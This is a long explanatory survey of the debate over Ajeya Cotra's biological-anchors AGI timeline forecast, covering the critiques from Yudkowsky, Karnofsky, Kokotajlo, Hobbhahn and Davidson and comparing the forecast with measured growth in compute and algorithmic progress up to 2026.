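Karnofsky rejects the premise that the earlier forecasts were bad. He thinks Moravec's looks impressive, given that it was made decades ahead about a technology nobody knew how to build. He accepts Yudkowsky's reading of that forecast for the sake of argument, widens it to 2010 to 2020, and compares it with the view most people held, that AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, where he guesses Yudkowsky's median lies, he would consider Moravec's forecast extremely good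 and take it as some evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. In that case, he argues, "a few decades" has been a reasonable forecast for the last few decades, and Cotra's report is no worse for giving the same one.

This is generous given Karnofsky's own expectations. His median is about 2060, so Moravec would be off by 40 to 50 years, which is impressive only compared with people who made no forecast. The dates Moravec actually gave for human-level machines, 2028 and 2038, make a much stronger case. They have not yet passed, so Yudkowsky cannot count them as a failure.

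Moravec's forecast would be awkward support for Cotra's, though, because he made no allowance for the enormous training runs in hers. If machines do match people by 2028, his success will be a reason to think she allowed too much for training and her median was too late.

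## Does being less sure mean expecting AGI later?

Everyone in this dispute admits they might be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Some people think this alone should make anyone who expects AGI soon expect it later. Near the end of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky gives this view to a character named Humbali, who presents himself as defending good calibration and intellectual humility.

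Humbali reasons that Yudkowsky, who seems to expect AGI well before 2050, must put more probability than Cotra does on each of the years before then. Yudkowsky's forecast is therefore more concentrated than hers, and so more confident. Humbali argues that if Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should be less confident and spread his probability over more years, which would move his median later, toward Cotra's.

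Yudkowsky doesn't attribute this argument to Open Philanthropy. When the OpenPhil character asks whether he thinks Open Philanthropy argues like Humbali, he answers "Good heavens, no!" He says the organisation had mostly kept to arguments about AI. But he had recently met an effective altruist who seemed puzzled and even offended that he didn't move toward Open Philanthropy's opinions to the extent he was unsure of his own. So refuting Humbali doesn't refute Cotra. But if Humbali were right, people with short timelines would have to move toward Cotra's date however good or bad her reasoning was.

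### Spread and date

Humbali measures confidence by entropy, which is a number for how widely a forecast spreads its probability. If a forecaster divides the future into periods and gives period i the probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one period has all the probability and highest when every period has an equal share. With eight periods the maximum is 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one of eight equally likely options.

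Here are two invented forecasts, both of which assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

| Decade | Later forecast | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2030 | 5% | 22% |
| 2031–2040 | 15% | 18% |
| 2041–2050 | 25% | 15% |
| 2051–2060 | 25% | 15% |
| 2061–2070 | 15% | 12% |
| 2071–2080 | 8% | 8% |
| 2081–2090 | 5% | 6% |
| 2091–2100 | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2050s | 2040s |
| Entropy | 2.66 bits | 2.83 bits |

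The forecast with the earlier median is also more spread out, so someone who held the later forecast and decided they had been too confident could switch to the earlier one and expect AGI sooner.

Humbali is right that an early median leaves little room before it. If there is an even chance of AGI by 2030, half the probability has to fit into a single decade. But the forecaster can spread the other half over any length of time. Spreading it evenly over the following 150 years brings the entropy to about 2.95 bits, higher than that of either forecast in the table.

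Yudkowsky refutes Humbali with a more extreme case. Suppose a forecaster reasons that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and will probably need about as long again. This forecast has a median 50,000 years away and very high entropy. But if the probability is spread evenly over 100,000 years, each millennium gets 1%, so the forecaster is 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that he would call this forecaster overconfident.

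He then suggests that a forecast with a median 30 years away and its probability spread over a century is about as uncertain as a forecast can be. A wider spread would imply that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and a narrower one that it probably will, and he considers both overconfident. But people can defend any median this way. Someone whose median is 15 years away can call a later one overconfident because it makes AGI unlikely within 15 years. And no one can be undecided about every date at once, because a person who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years and also a 50% chance within 60 is certain that it won't arrive in between.

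The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, traced the confusion to the definition of entropy. The formula above treats all periods as equal. The general version lets each period have its own starting weight, mᵢ:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ / mᵢ)

If a forecaster maximises this without any further information, the result is the starting weights, scaled to add up to one. The "least confident" forecast is therefore whatever the forecaster assumed at the beginning. Equal weights make sense for a shuffled pack of cards, because swapping the cards' labels changes nothing about what anyone knows. Years are different, as davidad points out, because reversing their order would change the problem completely. A forecaster also can't give every future year the same probability, because the years never run out. Equal weights require choosing a last year, and that choice determines the median.

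The choice of periods matters just as much. If a forecast covers the time from one to 128 years from now, giving each year an equal chance puts the median about 64 years away. Dividing the same time into seven doublings (one to two years, two to four, and so on up to 64 to 128) and giving each doubling an equal chance puts the median between 8 and 16 years away. Both forecasts have the maximum entropy for their own set of periods.

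### What to do about a mistake

A forecast already includes its author's uncertainty. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance by 2040 has already allowed a 40% chance that it won't arrive by then, and shouldn't change the numbers just because someone asks, "What if you're wrong?" Yudkowsky observes that this question sounds just as forceful after a person has corrected an error. If the question alone justified a change, it would justify another one right afterwards, and so on forever. He thinks the hard part is working out in which direction one is probably wrong.

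Finding an error is different because it is new information. One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued that correcting an error should move people back toward their prior, meaning what they believed before considering the faulty evidence. This can narrow a forecast. A physicist who thinks she has seen a stone fall upwards will be less sure about gravity until she finds that her camera was upside down. Likewise, someone who expected AGI in five years, read an argument for thirty and then found an error in it should go back to expecting it in five.

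The commenter thought that people mostly go wrong by never considering the right hypothesis, which is a good reason to widen a forecast. But people can sometimes tell what the possibilities they missed have in common, even if they can't describe any of them in detail. They can then correct the forecast in a particular direction. For example, Yudkowsky argues that researchers will find ways to build AGI with less compute, which points toward earlier dates. He also habitually allows for events to run slower than he guesses, which points toward later dates. In both cases he has a reason for the direction, which Humbali lacks.

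Humbali also keeps changing the number he wants everyone to fall back on. In the dialogue's 1988 section, he wants forecasts to centre on Moravec's 2010. By 2006 he admits this was a mistake and wants them to centre on the computation used by evolution. He argues that any unknown error in the new figure is equally likely to go either way, so people should widen their ranges without moving the middle. In 2020 he wants them to centre on 2050. Yudkowsky calls this a trap, because a number that Humbali labels a "base rate" keeps influencing people after they have rejected the reasoning behind it.

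### Deferring to informed people

Humbali's last argument is that Yudkowsky should move at least a little toward what other people think. Yudkowsky asks whether he means the person in the street, or everyone on Earth. Humbali is horrified, because he means himself and the people he spends time with, whom he calls "credible".

This is a caricature of a reasonable idea. When two people who are equally well informed and reason equally well disagree, neither has an obvious reason to assume the other is wrong, so each should give the other's answer some weight. Doing so could easily make an early forecast later, but the reason has nothing to do with entropy. Suppose the person with the earlier forecast in the table averages it with the later one, which belongs to someone equally competent. The median moves from about 2047 to the end of 2050, while the entropy falls from 2.83 bits to 2.81, so the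 person now expects AGI later but is slightly more confident by Humbali's measure.

A forecaster who defers to others moves toward their views, so the resulting date depends on whom the forecaster chooses. Polls of the public, of AI researchers and of people who worry about AI risk could all give different dates. In August 2021, Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that no field of experts was devoted to questions like his, so no expert consensus contradicted or supported his claims. He did think the best survey of AI researchers was broadly consistent with his views. A forecaster who defers may also count the same evidence repeatedly. If ten people hold a view because they all read Cotra's report, an eleventh who defers to them is giving weight to only one report.

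Yudkowsky refuses to defer at all. He says that at sixteen he noticed how important AGI would be, many years before most of the people now arguing with him, and that he doesn't regard them as his equals on the subject. Their arguments might move him, but their disagreement alone does not. This is a weak reason not to defer about dates. Seeing early that a technology will matter is a different skill from predicting when it will arrive, and because he has so little faith in intuitions about dates, he has more reason than most to average different people's estimates. He can consistently ignore Cotra's calculation, which he thinks is worthless, but he still has to decide how much weight to give the overall judgement of the people who disagree with him.

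### The burden of proof

Karnofsky gives a better argument for later dates in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He says that most of his case against shorter timelines would be that nobody has given strong positive arguments for them, and that a claim that timelines are shorter has to overcome a "nontrivial burden of proof".

Karnofsky had explained four months earlier what he meant by such a burden. He thinks that when people call a claim too wild to believe, they usually have in mind a simple comparison that makes it look unlikely. For example, a founder may say that her company will be the next Google, and her plan may have no visible flaw, but hardly any startups become Google. The comparison supplies a prior, and the founder has to show what makes her company different.

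For AI, one comparison comes from an Open Philanthropy report on what it calls semi-informative priors. Imagine someone who went into isolation when people started trying to build AI, which the report dates to 1956. Every year since then, this person has learned only how long people have been trying, how much they have invested and whether they have succeeded. The method is based on an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. In the simplest version, known as Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next year after N years of failure is 1/(N + 2). After 65 years that is 1 in 67, which adds up to about 19% over the 15 years to 2036. The report adapts the method and gets lower figures:

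| AGI by | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1% to 18% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3% to 25% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5% to 35% |

Doubt can justify expecting AGI later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036, then decides there is a 50% chance that their reasoning is worthless, in which case they would accept the report's 8%. Their new probability is 29%, halfway between the two. They expect AGI later because the prior they fall back on puts it later, and that prior is based on facts that anyone can check and dispute, such as the decades of failure to build AGI.

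Other comparisons imply very different burdens of proof. Karnofsky puts the chance that this century is the most important in history at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, if every century is equally likely and the human future is about as long as the past. He thinks the short history of civilisation and technology brings the chance to around 1 in 1,000, still about a hundredth of his own estimate. He is especially doubtful about transformative AI by 2036 because the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. But over the whole of economic history growth has mostly sped up, and one projection of that trend shows growth becoming explosive between 2043 and 2065.

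He concludes that the burden is real but not enormous. His own probability for 2060 is nearly four times the prior's, so he thinks the evidence about AI overcomes much of that burden. He also warns against overly general rules. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it.

The argument is sound within limits, but it is easy to count the burden of proof twice. On Karnofsky's reading, Cotra had already allowed for it when she called her 2052 median a central estimate, so a reader who moves that date later for the same reason is applying it again. The prior also deliberately leaves out everything people have learned about AI, so it should matter less as that evidence accumulates.

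### Deciding how to prepare

A commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that people who want to wait before preparing for AGI should have to justify waiting, even if it may be fair to ask those who expect AGI soon to prove their case when the question is when it will arrive. When AGI seems more than a generation away, people too easily put the work off, and the world will be unprepared if it comes sooner. Preparations made too early may still be useful later.

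Karnofsky agreed. His median estimate for AGI was decades away, but he said that he often acts as though it is about 10 to 15 years away, partly because he thought his work would make an especially large difference if AGI arrived around then. Even with only a 10% chance of AGI arriving that soon, work aimed at an early arrival is the better choice if it would do more than nine times as much good in that case as other work would do if AGI came later.

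A wide forecast can still support preparing for early AGI. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord put his median for transformative AI at 2038 but said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He stressed that this uncertainty is no excuse to relax. Planning only for the earliest dates also has drawbacks, because it can neglect work such as training researchers or building a new field, which can take a decade to produce results.

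## How did critics who kept the framework reach earlier dates?

Cotra published her model as a spreadsheet, so readers who disagreed with an input could change it and see how the date changed. Yudkowsky thought no choice of inputs could fix the method. Four other people, including Cotra, kept the framework and reached median dates between about 2030 and 2043.

Daniel Kokotajlo belongs to the rationalist community and published his case on LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, also posted his case there and discussed it with Kokotajlo, so he belongs to the community at least loosely. Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson wrote as staff of Open Philanthropy, which has its roots in effective altruism. They posted on LessWrong and took advice from members of the rationalist community, but were not part of it in the same sense.

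### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo found that most of his disagreements with Cotra's report hardly affected her date. For example, he thought the price of computation might keep falling as fast as it had in the past, but even treating this as certain only moved her median to about 2045. Her date depended most on her probability distribution for how much computation a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020.

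In March 2021 Kokotajlo turned that input into a thought experiment, *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). In the scenario, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, but researchers have only the ideas they really had. DeepMind, which in reality trained AlphaStar with about 10²³ FLOP, could use 10³⁵ instead. He asks what people would build over the next five years, and how likely it is that they would have transformative AI by the end of 2020.

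This amounts to asking how likely it is that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough with 2020's methods. Kokotajlo measured Cotra's published graph with a ruler and found that her answer was about 50%. Her weights are consistent with this. The medium-horizon anchor, which gets 30 percentage points, has its median near 10³⁵, and 35 points lie on each side of it.

Kokotajlo describes five projects. One, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, making it about the size of a human brain. He estimates that it would match AlphaStar at StarCraft after at most 10³⁰ FLOP of training. Its developers could then give it as much practice at each of the 30,000 games in the online store Steam and still use only about a tenth of the budget. He suggests that a network this large might learn skills that carry over between games. The developers could use the rest of the budget to train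 it to predict text, images and video from the internet, and to let billions of people talk to it.

Another project, Amp(GPT-7), starts with a language model almost a million times the size of GPT-3, trained on the world's text, audio and video. People write a library of prompts for it, each for one small job, and the model learns to combine them into what Kokotajlo calls a bureaucracy. To check an article, for example, one call to the model might pick out the factual claims, another might turn each claim into a web search, and a third might compare the results. The developers then run 50,000 bureaucracies, make slightly changed copies of the best ones, and repeat this for 50,000 generations.

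The other three projects are rerunning evolution in a virtual world, searching for engineering designs in very detailed simulations, and searching among simulated brains based on a rough scan of a real one. Kokotajlo thought each of the five would probably lead to something transformative. He put the probability of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%. His reasoning alone would have given 99%, but he lowered it to allow for possibilities he hadn't thought of and for other people's judgement.

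### From the answer to a date

To show how this changes the forecast, Kokotajlo supposes that someone answers 80%. Cotra put 50% of her probability below 10³⁵, so another 30 percentage points have to move there. He spreads them in proportion to the probability already below that level, which multiplies each part of it by 1.6. The new median is where Cotra's curve reached about 31%. Her curve passed 30% shortly after 2040, so the median moves about ten years earlier.

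By the same rule, Kokotajlo's 90% would move the median only slightly further, to where Cotra's curve had reached 28%. His timelines were shorter because he also put more probability on much smaller increases in computation. He thought about 45 percentage points each should go to the first six orders of magnitude and the next six. He was also quite confident that if a million times more computation was enough, transformative AI would arrive by 2030. Those two judgements alone imply a probability of about 45% by 2030, and he remembers getting a median of about 2030 after adjusting each input in Cotra's spreadsheet.

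Someone can be less confident than Kokotajlo and still get an early date. Carlsmith, whose study of the brain Cotra had used, gave a 65% chance that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, and a 25% chance that six would. Kokotajlo guessed that this put Carlsmith's median at about ten orders of magnitude. He entered that figure in Davidson's later model and got a date of about 2033.

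### Objections to the thought experiment

Some readers doubted the individual projects. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why, if a search among simulated brains would work, nobody had yet done it for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's figures, running 100 generations of 100 worm brains for a simulated day each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost about $3. Kokotajlo replied that this was the least promising of his five projects, though he still thought it more likely than not to succeed. He also argued that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each neuron separately, while a human brain has far too many neurons for that. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the search would cost $300.

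Another reviewer liked the question but thought the project descriptions covered inputs and left out results. One description, for example, had engineers running simulations with a million times more computation, but left out what they would be able to design. The reviewer also worked out a smaller version of Amp that would fit within GPT-3's training budget, with about 1,600 generations instead of 50,000, and asked what 1,600 generations would be too few to achieve, if they were too few.

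Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued more for the results. He had hoped readers would attack particular designs so that he could defend them in the comments. He was also uneasy about publishing sketches of an AGI, and he chose twelve orders of magnitude partly to keep the designs further from anything a company could build soon. These reasons are understandable, but readers still have to imagine how a very large training run would produce a machine that can transform the economy, which is the most important step. Kokotajlo calls the examples "intuition pumps", and they persuade mainly people who already expect larger networks to keep becoming more capable. He later listed ways the projects could fail, including that language models might stop improving with scale, as he thought older networks arguably had.

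Three alignment researchers published a longer review in the style of a journal peer review. They found the projects worrying and broadly agreed that Cotra should have put more probability below 10³⁵. But they thought the post mattered for timelines only if developers could get a trillion times more computation fairly soon, which they saw no argument for. Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect that increase either. He was arguing that if 10³⁵ FLOP would almost certainly be enough, smaller amounts were also more likely to be enough than Cotra thought.

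The reviewers accepted that they had partly misread Kokotajlo, but they still doubted that examples of what twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute could do showed anything about six. One of them explained the problem with two coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 when the second coin lands heads and 3 when it lands tails. The probabilities of the three scores are 50%, 25% and 25%. Learning that the second coin landed heads rules out a score of 3 and raises the probability of a 2 to 50%, but the probability of a 1 stays at 50%. Kokotajlo's proportional rule would have raised the probability of a 1 to 67%. Similarly, a person may expect AGI with little compute only if some particular shortcut works, and learning that an enormous training run would also work is no evidence about the shortcut.

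Kokotajlo conceded that nobody should apply the proportional rule blindly, but argued that the alternative looks strange. Someone who gives an 80% chance that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough, but only 20% for six, has to put 60 percentage points between six and twelve and very little just above twelve. He didn't see how anyone could know enough to consider a requirement of eleven orders of magnitude so much more likely than one of thirteen.

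This exchange matters for the ten-year figure because the size of the correction depends on where the extra 30 points of probability go. If they all landed just below 10³⁵, the median would hardly move. Kokotajlo is right that such a distribution would be hard to defend, so the correction is probably substantial for anyone who shares his view of the projects. But the thought experiment provides little evidence about how much probability should go to the lower amounts.

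### Keeping the model or discarding it

Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky both thought Cotra's date was too late, but they disagreed completely about her model. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo called her report the best writing on timelines he knew, and said he explained his own view as agreement with hers, with some exceptions. He compared her framework to a climate model, a comparison Karnofsky had rejected. He thought people should build their forecasts on the framework instead of averaging it with other methods. Someone who believed data was the real obstacle, for example, could enter a higher requirement and a different rate of progress.

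In December 2025, in the comments on his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky summarised his original reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He also asked Kokotajlo why, if the same framework could produce 2030 or 2050, people did not admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it.

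Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way around. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe and that intuition was still central to his own forecasts. He valued the model because it helped him state and refine his intuitions.

Yudkowsky's criticism is fair but limited. Kokotajlo's 90% is as much a personal judgement as Cotra's weights, and he used the biological anchors only as part of the basis for his own distribution. The calculation cannot settle the date without such judgements. But by keeping the framework, Kokotajlo could show which judgement separated him from Cotra and roughly how many years it moved the forecast. Yudkowsky said only that her date was too late, so readers could not tell how much to correct it.

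### Cotra's own revision

In August 2022 Cotra published *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, which moved her median to about 2040. She gave a 15% probability by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She kept her estimate of the brain's computation and changed what she thought developers would need to build.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Two years later, she thought a model that could automate most of the work of AI research would be enough. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made their research ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them.

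This change also shortened the horizons she expected. She had still seen little evidence that developers could, with little computation, train a model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but she now doubted that the earliest transformative models would need this ability. A model that writes code can learn from the vast supply of existing programs, and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code. She therefore began giving substantial weight to the possibility that training a transformative model would take about as much computation as scaling up a language model like GPT-3 to roughly the size of a brain. The horizon for such a model is about one second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds for her old short-horizon anchor.

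She also corrected her estimate of the price of computation in 2020, which had been too high by a factor of nearly ten. In the simplified version of her calculation, this correction moves the forecast about four years earlier. And she stopped assuming that chips and algorithms would improve along fixed trends, because profitable AI products would attract more research money and AI systems might do some of the research.

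One commenter objected that faster programmers would not speed up AI research by much if researchers were mostly waiting for computers. Others questioned an adjustment toward later dates. In 2022, DeepMind researchers worked out a better balance between model size and training text, which calls for more text for a model of any given size. Cotra took this as a reason for slightly later dates, because a brain-sized model would now need more training. A commenter found it odd that a more efficient way to reach a given level of performance could make AGI seem further away. It does so only if a transformative model has to be about as large as a brain, so Cotra's biological assumption was still affecting her forecast.

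### Hobbhahn's list

Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) goes through the inputs one by one. He writes that he collected his disagreements before he knew which way they would move the date, and that he would have published the result even if the date had been later. He gives a best guess and a more aggressive estimate.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
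|---|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Computation to run the model, compared with a brain | 10 times as much | About a third | A tenth |
| Weight on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors | 25% | 34% | 56% |
| Weight on the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
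| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Hobbhahn thought an AI would need less computation than the brain, because people learn from only one lifetime of experience and could probably manage with smaller brains if they had more data. His best guess for the computation needed to run the model is about 30 times lower than Cotra's. In Cotra's formula, a model that takes less computation to run also has fewer parameters and needs less data, so the computation needed to train the three neural networks falls by a factor of about 500.

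He also thought Cotra's measure of algorithmic progress missed much of the industry's work, such as improvements made by AI systems themselves and software that helps programs use AI chips better. Of his changes, only the slower fall in prices made the date later. He withdrew that change in 2023, after finding that prices had fallen faster for the less precise arithmetic that AI systems mostly use.

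Hobbhahn also criticized the model's structure because it uses a single value for how quickly algorithms improve and another for how quickly computation gets cheaper, although nobody knows either rate and both may change. He thought these should be probability distributions that vary over time, and that fixing them made the model overconfident. His personal forecast was therefore wider than his best guess for the model, with a median of about 2041, and it also allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions that the model leaves out. This is a good objection to the width of Cotra's curve, but allowing for more uncertainty made Hobbhahn's date later. His date was earlier than hers because he thought particular inputs were wrong. By December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier.

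### When AI speeds up AI research

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the computation required but changed the part of the model that Kokotajlo had mostly left unchanged. He got a median of 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for her model.

The trends in Cotra's forecast don't depend on how capable AI becomes. In Davidson's model, companies spend more on chips, research and training as AI becomes more valuable, and the extra spending speeds up progress. AI systems also start to do some of the research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter post about the report, he estimates that automating 20% of the intellectual work in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. Each improvement helps AI take over more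 of the work, so progress keeps accelerating.

He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of all intellectual work in the economy to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that this requires 10,000 times more effective compute. In his model, people would take about 12 years to achieve that increase without help from AI, and about five years with it. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median fell to about three years.

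Davidson used Cotra's requirement, so the ten-year difference comes entirely from what happens before it is met. His correction can therefore be combined with Kokotajlo's. His median requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* reports that a version of Davidson's model with a median of 10³¹ FLOP gives a date of about 2033, and *Takeoff speeds update*, which also uses later data, gives a date of around 2030.

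The idea of adding these effects did not come from Yudkowsky's essay. An engineer who worked on the model recalled that Davidson already had the basic version in a spreadsheet by December 2021, the month the essay appeared. Davidson credits Shulman with many of the central ideas, and Kokotajlo wrote most of the shorter post's description of the framework.

Davidson's model still assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, an assumption Yudkowsky thought was probably false. It also leaves out data shortages and the delay between developing an AI system and using it, both of which could make AGI arrive later. Kannegieter, who studied the report and presented a critique to Davidson, offered five arguments for a later median, and Davidson encouraged him to publish them.

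The 2026 model from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, still estimates how much effective compute developers will need. It bases that estimate on the length of the programming tasks AI systems can complete, rather than on the brain's computation.

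## Which side have events since 2020 supported?

Six years of data on the trends Cotra extrapolated suggest that her date of 2052 was much too late, as Yudkowsky said, though mostly for a different reason from the one he stressed. Several of his predictions can also now be checked. Nobody has built an AGI as of December 2026, so nobody can say exactly how far off her date was.

### Forecast and measured growth

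Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten draws on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox graded Davidson's model, the 2023 extension of Cotra's, against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and the latest projections of AI companies' plans. Most of Crox's criticisms apply to Cotra's model too.

The report card separates gains from better algorithms from growth in physical computation, which depends on spending, prices and the length of training runs.

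| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency from better algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the expected total divided by the expected gain from algorithms. The expected growth of effective compute and the measured growth of physical computation are both 3.6, but this seems to be a coincidence and not a mistake. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and prices but left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the measured 3.6 by 1.4 leaves 2.6 for spending and prices together, which is close to the expected 2.8.

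The rate of 3.6-fold a year can apply only to the early years of Cotra's forecast, so it makes the forecast look better than it was. From 2025, she assumed that spending would double every two years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Combined with the slow algorithmic progress she assumed, this makes effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year.

Her forecast of spending up to 2025 was good. She expected a $1 billion training run by that year, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train by one estimate. But the slowdown she expected afterwards has not begun. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

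Those totals include much more than single training runs, but the world's stock of AI hardware is growing at a similar pace. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year.

### How one study misled the forecast

The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%. She had warned that she spent less time on it than on any other main component of her model.

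Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to train a model to the same performance fell 44-fold over seven years, an average of 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra's other evidence showed no faster progress. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved its running time about every 13 months over two decades. Christiano's summary of an older survey of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. By comparison, a threefold gain each year halves the computation needed every seven and a half months.

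Cotra then adjusted the image-recognition figure towards slower progress, because progress on general intelligence was harder to measure. She also thought that halving the computation required might take separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to adjust the figure towards faster progress.

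Cotra's choice of study contributed more to her error than her adjustment of its figure. Lowering the rate from 1.7-fold to 1.3-fold accounts for a little under a third of the gap between her rate and the measured one, in orders of magnitude. If she had used the study's figure unchanged, her rate would still have been far too low.

Alexander blames the kind of task the study measured. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one. Matching a network from 2012 had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the obvious savings, while frontier models had much more room to improve. Similarly, in chess, better software saved far more computation at the 2015 level of play than at the 1995 level.

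Other forecasters did no better than Cotra. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest. For 2024 to 2030, superforecasters expected algorithms to improve by 0.09 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and experts expected 0.15 to 0.23. Cotra's rate is about 0.11 on this scale, and the measured rate is about 0.48. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow by only 6% to 11% a year up to 2050. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070. So people who thought her forecast too aggressive were further from the measured trends than she was.

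Hobbhahn came closer in 2022, when he proposed faster algorithmic progress, but even his aggressive estimate had the required computation halving at most once a year. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an apparently complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, some of which were rough guesses. He was mainly concerned with the falling price of computation and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about the price but right about the general problem.

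### What the correction does to the date

The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and a typical requirement in Cotra's model is about 10³⁵, so effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor of g each year, this takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years.

| Rates corrected | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
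| Physical computation | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress makes the forecast date nine years earlier, and correcting only physical computation makes it four years earlier. This supports Alexander's view that one badly estimated number caused most of the forecast's error.

But the first row gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. Much of the remaining difference comes from the slower growth she assumed after 2025. At 2.4-fold a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 31 years, which gives roughly her original date.

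Cotra's cap on algorithmic progress was also a serious error. For the medium-horizon anchor, it limited the reduction in required compute to about a thousandfold, which developers would have reached at the measured rate in a little over six years, around 2026. Even with both growth rates corrected, keeping this cap would give a date of about 2036.

Estimates of the measured rate run from about 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, but this range changes the time needed for twelve orders of magnitude by less than two years. It is less certain that the rate will last, because experiments with old and new networks suggest that much of the gain appears only as computing budgets grow.

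Training runs also cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI explains that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. If developers did not compensate with more chips, growth in effective compute would fall to about 7.6-fold a year, which would delay the date in the last row by less than a year.

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's forecast for AGI moved to 2030. This is slightly earlier than simple division gives, as expected from a model in which AI systems help with research. But the result is less secure than it looks, because in a separate update of the model, correcting the growth rates moved the forecast only to late 2034. Reaching about 2030 also required lowering the amount of computation needed for AGI, based on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about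 2.5% of AI research tasks.

### Did the anchors turn out to be right?

Alexander thinks the anchors held up surprisingly well. The lowest and highest roughly cancel out, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. He also finds that the anchors fit how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. He admits this may be luck.

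Alexander's evidence on horizons is weaker. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the systems can complete. By early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. Alexander concludes that a horizon of seconds was not enough for AGI, and that a horizon of years is probably unnecessary because people can usually divide long projects into shorter tasks.

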